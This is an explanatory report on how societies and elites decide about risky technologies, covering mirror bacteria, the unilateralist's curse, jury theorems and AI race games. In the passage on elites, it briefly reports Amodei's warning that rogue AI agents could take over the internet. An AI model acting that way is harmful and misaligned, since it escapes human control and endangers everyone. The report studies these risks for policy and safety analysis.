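# Collective decisions about powerful technologies when elites fail to coordinate

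## What is a collective decision about a technology, and how can elites fail to coordinate?

A collective decision about a technology sets binding rules for one or more societies on whether people may develop or use it, and on what terms. Parliaments, courts, regulators and treaty conferences make these decisions, sometimes long after the technology has arrived. The decision is hardest when a technology could bring large gains but also carries a small or disputed chance of catastrophe, because whoever builds it imposes both on people who had no part in the decision.

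Mirror life is a current example. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural organisms use almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but scientists have begun early work towards it. According to the World Health Organization's briefing *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), success could plausibly end in catastrophe. Immune systems evolved to recognise natural bacteria, and so did the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape all of them, infect people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species. Most antibiotics would not work on it. The main benefit would be producing mirror molecules for medicine in bulk, but chemists could probably make enough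 of those without mirror bacteria.

WHO puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), written for the research institute RAND, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The work would need large investments, so probably only a few laboratories could do it at first, but a single success would expose everyone to the risk. Philosophers call the resulting tendency towards rash action the unilateralist's curse. The synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Even so, nobody has the authority to decide for everyone who would bear the risk, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving difficult.

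### Four tasks

A collective decision procedure is a rule that turns many people's judgments into one binding choice. Examples include votes, court rulings, agency reviews and treaties. To settle a question about a technology, people must estimate the technology's effects, combine their judgments of those effects, make an authoritative choice, and enforce it. The procedure can fail at any of these steps, and mirror life presents problems at all four.

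Scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades, WHO notes, but nobody assessed them thoroughly until December 2024, when 38 scientists from nine countries published an assessment in *Science*. Because the organism does not exist, they had no outbreaks to count and had to reason from what biologists know about immunity and ecology. Such estimates leave more room for honest disagreement than accident statistics do.

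The 38 scientists agreed that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a similar appeal. But signatures are a weak way to combine judgments, because no rule determines whose signatures count or how many would settle the matter. Scientists also agree less about the research that could lead to mirror organisms. Some want to draw the line at the mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would assemble mirror proteins, while others are still debating which enabling technologies, if any, researchers should avoid.

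Somebody then has to decide what to do about mirror biology. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, but laboratories don't have to follow the recommendation. Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. WHO says it is following the science and talking to those concerned. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against the research, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on a new American policy for dangerous biological research.

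That American policy also shows the limits of enforcement. The White House bars federal money for mirror-life research, and researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and any chance of new life-science grants for up to five years. This threat is serious for a university but much weaker for a laboratory with a private backer. The government also cannot regulate privately funded work as it plans to until Congress passes a new law.

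### How elites fail to coordinate

In this report, elites are the people whose choices or opinions strongly shape policy: heads of government, legislators, senior officials, company leaders and leading scientists. An elite coordination failure occurs when they do not settle on a joint course of action because they disagree about facts, have opposing interests, or cannot trust one another to keep an agreement.

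In September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours, leading figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had endorsed the idea, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia rejected it. President Trump opposed tighter rules, warning that they could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

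Some of this is a disagreement about facts, such as whether competition makes AI companies careless. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" on safety. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta holds nearly the opposite view, that legal liability and self-interest already push every laboratory to move only as fast as it safely can. Better evidence about how companies behave under pressure could in principle narrow the gap.

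Climate change is a clearer case of conflicting interests. Two governments can accept the same science and still want different policies, because the harm will fall disproportionately on poor people in poor countries. This is one reason policy-makers have had little personal incentive to solve the problem, according to *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), a set of historical comparisons by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. More evidence about the climate would not remove this conflict, but compensation might.

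Lack of trust can defeat a bargain that both sides want. The economist James Miller imagined the American and Chinese militaries agreeing to develop superhuman AI slowly, for safety. Each might then speed up, either in secret to get there first or for fear that the other had already done so, and both would be racing towards a danger they understand. Amodei accepts a similar limit, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over those of authoritarian states, above all China. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Where this kind of failure has a remedy, it is a way for each side to check that the other is keeping its word.

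In practice, it is hard for outsiders to tell which failure they are seeing. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says market forces suffice and no new laws are needed. He may well believe this, but his company also has a commercial interest in selling AI chips. People who call for a slowdown face suspicion about their motives too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season manoeuvre.

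Elites can agree and still fail to coordinate. The scientists who study mirror life, for example, mostly agree about the organism but have no binding rule. Elites can also coordinate on a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove good judgment.

### Two errors, and the problem of timing

A society can go wrong about a technology by allowing what it should have stopped, or by stopping what it should have allowed. Amodei describes both errors, writing that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless." The harm from a wrongly permitted technology tends to be visible, with victims and an inquiry, while the harm from a wrongly blocked one is mostly the absence of benefits people would have had. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a rule had delayed that cure for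 longer, most of the additional people who died would never have known that the rule had contributed to their deaths.

A single policy can be both too strict and too lax. The American rules that cut off funding for mirror life also cover pathogen research in general. They grew out of a 2025 order under which agencies halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. The projects remain on hold. According to 虎嗅网, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight of dangerous research, told reporters that the policy might turn out to be too lax as well as too strict. Its wording is vague enough that researchers cannot easily tell in advance which experiments it forbids. Cautious researchers may then abandon harmless work while a private laboratory continues more dangerous work.

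Treating the choice as yes or no is a simplification. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI as a dice roll with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. This is also true of most technologies. The two errors can still occur in a milder form, when safeguards are too weak for the danger or so heavy that they do more harm than they prevent.

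Timing makes both errors harder to avoid. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's development, when people could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. Once those consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". By then, firms have typically invested, workers have trained, and other systems depend on the technology. Decision-makers therefore risk stopping something useful on thin evidence if they act early, and being unable to act on better evidence if they wait for it.

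Collingridge thought societies could escape the trap. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it. Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open so that they never depend on one, to prefer technologies that still work tolerably after a mistake, and to make decisions "corrigible", meaning easy to reverse. A system of many small units is easier to adjust than one made of a few huge, specialised units.

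This advice is sensible for power stations. It is less helpful when there may be no chance to correct a first mistake, because nobody could recall a self-replicating mirror bacterium once it had spread. The case for deciding early about mirror bacteria is strong, and a ban would give up little, since chemistry can supply most of what the organism offers. The expected benefits of AI are enormous, so the same early caution would give up far more if it proved mistaken.

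### Would elites handle AI "just fine"?

Collingridge also suggested that when people know little early on about a new technology, they may be able to draw on what they know about similar decisions. Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, took roughly that approach in 2013 when he asked whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of human-level AI "just fine", without special efforts by people already worried about it. He wanted to know which past events resembled the problem and how well elites had handled them.

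He began with an argument for hope. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, while noting that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser did not endorse it himself, and warned that in its rough form it was not deductively valid. It has three premises:

- Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI.
- If they come, elites will probably take safety measures.
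- If elites take safety measures, those measures will suffice.

The argument for expecting visible signals is based on how research usually progresses. New ideas tend to need years of tweaking before they work, and performance in fields such as vision, speech and robotics had mostly improved smoothly. Researchers would see machines match people at one task after another, and could also track how far AI systems had become able to improve themselves.

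The premise that elites would then act rests partly on precedent. Governments took effective measures against the risk of asteroid impacts, and they spend heavily on climate change even though its worst effects will mostly fall on other people. An AI catastrophe would also harm the decision-makers, so selfishness should favour caution. The weakness in this reasoning is that a company that slows down bears the losses from the delay alone, while everyone shares the added safety. In this respect, the incentives resemble those for carbon emissions.

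The last premise, that the measures will suffice, depends on the most things going right. Leaders would have to find the best experts, perhaps by simple rules of thumb such as looking for Nobel prizes, and arms races would have to be possible to overcome. Controllable designs might turn out to be the easiest to build, and early AI systems might help solve the safety problems of later ones.

Muehlhauser gave a reason for doubt at each step. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%. Elites, he wrote, often fail to take effective action despite plenty of warning. And he thought their safety measures would probably be insufficient. Doubts like these add up quickly in a chain. If each premise has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 51%. (Things could still turn out well by some other route, luck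 included.)

By September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies, including Amodei, were themselves warning of disaster, which bears on the premise about signals. Amodei thought rogue AI agents could take over the internet within as little as six months. But elites may not act on such warnings. Berkowitz observed at the time that the companies that endorsed a slower pace had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

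In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI* (2013), Muehlhauser answered "probably not" and collected opinions from others, cautioning that they did not represent any particular group. The pessimists included the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the cryptographer Wei Dai, who expected that any last-minute effort by elites to slow AI down would likely come too late. The philosopher Ken Taylor compared AI to nuclear technology, which emerged in wartime and so had little chance of being used well. James Miller argued that investors would overvalue bets that pay off only if the world survives, because if it doesn't, nobody will be around to regret the loss. The economist Robin Hanson found Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely but did not explain why.

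On the hopeful side, Anna Salamon, then at MIRI, observed that someone would have benefited from a German atomic bomb, whereas nobody benefits from an AI that kills everyone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected developers to meet easier control problems before harder ones and to have commercial reasons to solve each as it arose. Jonah Sinick, formerly a researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was struck by how often people avert bad outcomes, as with the thousands of nuclear weapons that nobody has used since 1945. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought humanity had handled the nuclear threat dishonestly, but he was encouraged by the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries.

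Sinick's historical work for MIRI is slightly at odds with his optimism. He studied the 2008 financial crisis, chiefly through one book by the economist Alan Blinder, and found that senior officials seemed to have ignored a regulator's warnings about excessive borrowing. Some risks were no agency's responsibility, and some of the key figures in finance collected large bonuses. The case is telling because the crash hurt many powerful people, who had strong selfish reasons to prevent it and did not. He judged the Cuban missile crisis similarly, concluding that even if the chance of all-out nuclear war was only 1%, leaders with their own lives at stake had run a terrible risk. The response to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer looked more encouraging, and perhaps surprisingly swift, but he had read only part of one book about it. MIRI called the financial crisis "some small reason to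 be concerned" and drew no confident conclusion from so few cases.

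## Why do well-meaning actors go wrong when each decides alone?

A group can decide badly even when every member wants only the common good, without the bonuses, rivalry or mistrust that explain many other bad decisions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain how in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose any one of several people, acting alone, could take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it if they honestly judge it beneficial. The person who acts will be the one with the most favourable estimate, which is usually too favourable.

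In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin brought one or two dozen European rabbits to Australia, which then had almost no wild ones. Many other people could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They became a hated pest and ruined large areas of farmland. His decision is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which also makes mirror bacteria hard to rule out.

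### The arithmetic of acting alone

Suppose N actors are considering a project whose true value to the world, V, is unknown. The project is good if V is positive and bad if V is negative. Each actor's estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. Each actor goes ahead if their estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. When V is negative, an actor goes wrong only if their error is larger than −V, because only then does the estimate come out positive. The probability of this is

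p = 1 − F(−V)

All N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The project's net harm is then about the size of a typical error. A single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols. With twenty actors the chance is 97%, even though each actor is as careful as before.

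A good project runs almost no risk under the same rule. If V = +1, all five actors would have to be too gloomy at once for nobody to go ahead, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. The errors of individuals are symmetrical, but the rule turns them into a strong bias towards action. Other rules applied to the same five people give very different results:

| How the five actors decide | Bad project (V = −1) goes ahead | Good project (V = +1) does not happen |
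|---|---|---|
| Any one can go ahead | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates and act on the result | 1% | 1% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

This problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders compete for something whose exact value nobody knows, the one with the highest estimate wins and has probably paid too much. The curse gets worse as more bidders take part. Unlike a bidder who overpays and loses their own money, however, a unilateralist who makes a mistake harms everyone.

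The damage is greatest when nobody can undo what one actor has done alone. Even when people can undo it, they waste effort on the repair, and two actors who disagree may keep undoing each other's work.

### When any one actor can say no

The same formula applies to vetoes with the signs reversed. Suppose V = +1 and each of five actors can block the project, and does so if their own estimate is negative. At least one of them will then block this good project about 58% of the time. Armstrong (2012) writes in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that a rule of unanimity leaves the decision to the most pessimistic actor.

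The United Nations Security Council is a partial example, because each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto any resolution that is not purely procedural. In September 2025 the United States alone vetoed a draft on the Middle East that the other 14 members supported, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). A year later Russia and China ended the mandate of the experts who monitored sanctions against Iran, including those over its nuclear programme, by vetoing an extension that 11 of the 15 members had voted for, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation that follows the Council, counted seven vetoed drafts in 2024, the most since 1986.

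The 58% figure is not an estimate for the Council. Governments cast many vetoes out of national interest, though they usually defend them by appealing to the common good. In 2011, for instance, the United States said that a resolution condemning Israeli settlements would hinder peace talks. The Council's rule also differs from plain unanimity. A permanent member with mild doubts can abstain without blocking a resolution, and a resolution also needs nine votes in favour. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes a Russian draft that failed without any veto because only three members voted for it and eleven abstained.

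Even so, the model shows a weakness in the common idea that dangerous matters call for unanimous consent. Unanimity makes rash action very rare but rash blocking common. Its effect also depends on what the actors are voting on. If every country must approve a technology, the most worried country can block it, but if every country must approve a treaty restricting the technology, the least worried country can block the treaty, leaving each country free to build the technology on its own. Requiring consensus for all binding rules can therefore produce both the veto problem and the original curse.

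### Why majorities do better, and when they don't

Majority voting does well in the table because of a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Errors tend to cancel out in a majority vote. The curse arises when any member can act alone, because the outcome then depends on the most extreme judgment in the group, which is likely to contain a large error.

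A reliable group can still look divided. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that when 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers take each side on about 61% of questions. Open disagreement among experts is thus weak evidence that the group cannot judge a question. The majority is less reliable when the margin is narrow, however. When 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right in about 94% of cases overall, but in only about 85% of those where the vote splits eight to six.

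Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters have usually seen the same evidence and learned the same concepts and methods. If the evidence is misleading, it will mislead most of them together. On more realistic assumptions, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty, at roughly the probability that the shared evidence points the right way.

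Researchers have measured this effect in AI models, which can answer thousands of questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and checked them against the majority view of 100 people. The number of truly independent votes in such a panel is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

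where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

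In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 language models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Scientists and ministers may be more varied than language models, so the exact figures do not apply to them. But people who trained in the same field and read the same reports have similar reasons to make the same mistakes.

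Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose that half the variance in each of the five actors' errors comes from a source they all share. The chance that at least one carries out the bad project then falls from 58% to about 41%, while the chance that a majority backs it rises from 3% to about 11%. If the five share all their errors, they behave like one person, and both figures are 16%. A common blind spot among laboratories therefore reduces the danger of having many of them, but it also makes their agreement less reassuring.

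### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who are acting for the common good and could start or block something alone. Under this principle, they should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's bias if everyone followed it. There are three main ways to put this into practice.

The most obvious remedy is for the actors to share what they know before anyone acts. In the example with five actors, averaging all the estimates cuts the chance of a mistake to about 1%, which beats even a majority vote. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who know each other's conclusions, must agree, but real experts start from different assumptions and often still disagree after long discussion. Actors also may not know who else is in a position to act. And sometimes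 they cannot share the information safely, because the decision is whether to release it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV.

An actor who cannot consult the others can still lower their own estimate of a project's value. Careful bidders at auctions offer less than they think the item is worth because they will win only if everyone else valued it less. Similarly, one actor's decision to go ahead makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead. So the actor should ask how good the project is likely to be, given that all the others looked at it and held back.

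Bostrom and colleagues work out how large the discount should be in a simple case, where the true values of projects also follow a normal distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each of N actors goes ahead only if their estimate exceeds a threshold T. The best threshold is the one that maximises

∫ V f(V) [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

Here f(V) describes how common projects of each value are, and the square brackets contain the probability that at least one estimate exceeds T. A lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two actors the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it is about 1. Raising the threshold from zero to 1 reduces the chance that four actors carry out a project with V = −1 from 50% to about 9%. But they then miss a project with V = +1 about 6% of the time, which almost never happens with a threshold of zero.

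Armstrong proved that if identical well-meaning actors adopt the best strategy they can all share, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. The method therefore does not depend on self-sacrifice. But to use it, people must estimate how many others could act and how reliable everyone's judgment is, and express the project's worth as a single number. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that many people could do this.

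Their remaining, simpler suggestion is that people keep their own opinion but let a group rule decide what they do, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most enthusiastic person will help. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut the risk in the example from 58% to 16%, though nobody would accept such a rule.

Existing laws and customs are more promising. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused. Where no rule exists, those able to act can create one, as American microbiologists did when they paused recombinant DNA research in 1974. Alternatively, they can hold a vote or, if they cannot communicate, each try to imagine how the vote would go. National law helps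 less when the effects cross borders, because the project will go ahead in whichever country views it most favourably.

### Who gets a vote?

Bostrom and colleagues start with a vote among the actors able to carry out the project, mainly because it is usually easy to tell who they are. They leave open whether this is the right group. Suppose three actors could go ahead and two want to, but nearly all of the millions of people affected object. A vote among the three would approve the project, and it is hard to see why the millions should accept the result.

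Limiting the vote in this way can also distort it. Some people are unable to go ahead only because they decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and stopped working towards it. A biologist who gave up trying to make mirror bacteria because of the danger would lose their vote, leaving the decision to those who had found the project attractive enough to continue.

But outsiders may know too little to judge. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) returns to the airborne HIV example. Nobody can ask the public whether to publish the recipe without revealing it. The scientists could instead imagine what people would choose if they knew the details, but they might just imagine people agreeing with them. Condorcet's theorem raises a related difficulty, because adding voters with worse judgment than the existing ones can make a majority less reliable,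 although extra votes also help cancel out individual mistakes. The philosopher David Estlund, as discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts that some people judge better than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. People left out of the decision could then fairly object to being ruled by the rest.

A vote should arguably also exclude some of those who could act. If four countries promise to accept the result and a fifth intends to go ahead regardless, letting the fifth vote would give it influence over the others without requiring it to give up its own freedom to act.

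Restricting the vote to a technology's potential builders looks hard to defend when the technology could kill people everywhere, because those builders are partly selected for their optimism. Giving everyone a vote would remove that bias but would not supply the missing knowledge. Condorcet's theorem cannot settle which group should vote, because it does not address whether people have a right to take part in decisions that endanger them.

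### Do sensible people already correct for it?

The 58% figure applies to people who act on their own estimate without asking why nobody else has acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines what fully rational people would do, drawing on a 1998 analysis of voting by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. In its example, several scientists must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist forms a private impression that is right 75% of the time.

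Suppose five scientists each follow their own impression, and one of them thinks publication would be good. Their choice matters only if the other four stay silent, which would mean all four had a negative impression. The chance that publication is good would then be only 1 in 28, so the scientist should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons like this, everyone stays silent whatever they think, and the scientist learns nothing from the others' silence. The scientist's own impression is then the best guide again, and the reasoning starts over.

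The scientists can escape this loop by deciding partly at random. In a group of 15, each scientist with a positive impression should publish with a probability of about 15%. The formulas in the post then imply that a harmful paper appears about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression. A beneficial paper fails to appear about 18% of the time. Adding more scientists hardly changes these figures, so a harmful paper no longer becomes almost certain as the group grows. With a majority vote, however, the same 15 scientists would publish a harmful paper only about 2% of the time. The post is not meant to refute Bostrom and colleagues, and the numbers strengthen the case for deciding together.

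It is less clear whether real people reason this way. The post cites an experiment in which individual jurors did consider when their vote would matter, and a study of federal auctions in which companies bid very sensibly. But a scientist who must decide once whether to release something dangerous cannot learn from losses as a company that bids often can.

According to the blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), people's instinct to go along with the group may already cancel out the curse. If so, adding a deliberate rule of conformity would make them too timid.

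### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history may count against their view. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In the 2013 draft, they admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this embarrassing. They dropped Galileo from the published version but kept the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the colleagues who could have leaked the papers presumably thought it was wrong to do so, and a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. A vote that included the American public might have gone the other way.

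*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, goes much further. Its examples of unilateralists include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The author argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to their friends and the risk of losing funding or even going to prison, and that a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. The author accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but thinks its dangers are well known and that well-meaning individuals add little to them. The author therefore concludes that people who want to stop something should point to its specific harms.

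One reply is that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, especially if the successes were rarer but more spectacular. Bostrom and colleagues add that the many decisions to press on with science may have amounted to one large bet, which society could have won by luck even if the odds were bad. Some of the essay's heroes also fit the model poorly. Tubman and the slaveholders did not disagree because one side had misjudged the common good, and any hospital could have stopped washing hands if Semmelweis had been wrong. One reader of the essay replied that new technologies increasingly have irreversible global effects. Another suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would keep the independent thinking that makes group judgments accurate.

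The argument about existing pressure to conform is harder to answer. If the curse has been offsetting too much deference to authority, removing only the curse could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues accept this but reply that such deference has probably weakened in science, where prizes now reward originality, so the curse may be more dangerous there than it used to be. This is plausible, though they don't measure either force.

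Stuart Armstrong offers a way to narrow the dispute in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). He accepts the theory but points out that institutions already control the problem in much of ordinary life. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Markets likewise benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of them fail. Most of the useful mavericks in the history of technology could fit this pattern, in which a mistake does little harm or somebody else catches it.

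Armstrong thinks people should worry about the curse in three kinds of cases where such protection is missing: small chances of enormous harm, badly regulated fields, and new technologies. In the 1920s, no authority was equipped to stop leaded petrol. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous relied on safety reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Such reviews had worked well enough for ordinary experiments. Armstrong places future AI in all three.

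He also expects estimates of rare disasters to vary more from person to person, because there is so little data to check them against. In the model, if the typical error doubles and the project is just as bad as before, the chance that at least one of five well-meaning actors goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%.

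## Why do rivals press on when they know the danger?

Well-meaning people fall into the unilateralist's curse because they judge a project differently, and they can mostly escape it by comparing their assessments. Rivals have a harder problem. Two developers can agree exactly about how dangerous a technology is and still both rush to build it, because each wants the prize for itself. Whether they do depends largely on how bad a catastrophe would be for them compared with how much they value the prize.

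### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each can either hold back and build carefully, or race. If both hold back, each has an even chance of the prize, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If both race, their chances are still even, but the risk rises to 20%. If only one races, it takes the prize, and the risk is 15%. If a catastrophe happens, each developer loses L, whoever caused it.

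A developer's expected result is its chance of the prize times 100, minus the probability of catastrophe times L:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 50 − 0.05L | −0.15L |
| **Race** | 100 − 0.15L | 50 − 0.20L |

Racing against a careful rival adds 50 to the expected prize and 10 percentage points to the risk, so it is worthwhile if L is below 500. Racing against a rival who is also racing adds the same 50 but only 5 percentage points of risk, because much of the danger is already there, so it is worthwhile if L is below 1,000.

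Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does when L is below 500. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting, although both would be better off if neither did. If L is 300, two careful developers can each expect 35, while two racing developers can each expect −10. But a developer with a careful rival can expect 55 instead of 35 if it races, and a developer with a racing rival can expect −45 instead of −10 if it holds back.

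When L is between 500 and 1,000, the developers are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. If L is 700 and the rival is careful, holding back is worth 15 and racing is worth −5. If the rival races, holding back is worth −105 and racing is worth −90. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither developer can do better by changing course alone. A developer should hold back if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above 1,000/L − 1, which is 43% when L is 700 but 82% when L is 550.

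Above 1,000, a developer does best to hold back, whatever the rival does. At that level even the careful project has a negative expected value, and both developers would be better off if nobody built the technology.

Suppose one developer puts L at 300 and the other at 700. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would hold back if it expected the first to do the same, but it expects the first to race, so it races too. Inspections would not help this pair, because the second developer is already right about what the first will do. Evidence that raised the first developer's estimate above 500 would help, as would a penalty of more than 20 for racing. Two developers who both put L at 700 need only a way to reassure each other. Elites who disagree about the size of the danger are therefore playing different games, and each side's preferred remedy can look foolish to the other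 even though both have reasoned correctly from their own estimates.

If the second developer put L above 1,000, it would hold back anyway and leave the prize to the rival that takes the danger less seriously.

The example leaves out any benefit from getting the technology sooner. If L is only 100, each developer is 15 worse off when both race than when both hold back. If earlier arrival were worth more than 15 to each of them, for example because it brought cures forward, an agreement to slow down would be a mistake.

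Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar dividing line for two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The country that builds it first gets A, the other gets B, and if either races, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A careful country facing a racing one still wins with probability x. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

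(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in an assurance game if c is larger. In this model, holding back is never the best reply to a racing rival, because one racing country already imposes the whole cost and a second adds nothing to it. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, which rules out the kind of disagreement that sent the two developers racing.

### How many corners will a team cut?

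Developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, the outcome of the race depends mostly on capability, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

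A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The team does not care who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

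s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Adding teams makes each one less careful, because a team that is unlikely to win anyway has less to lose by gambling.

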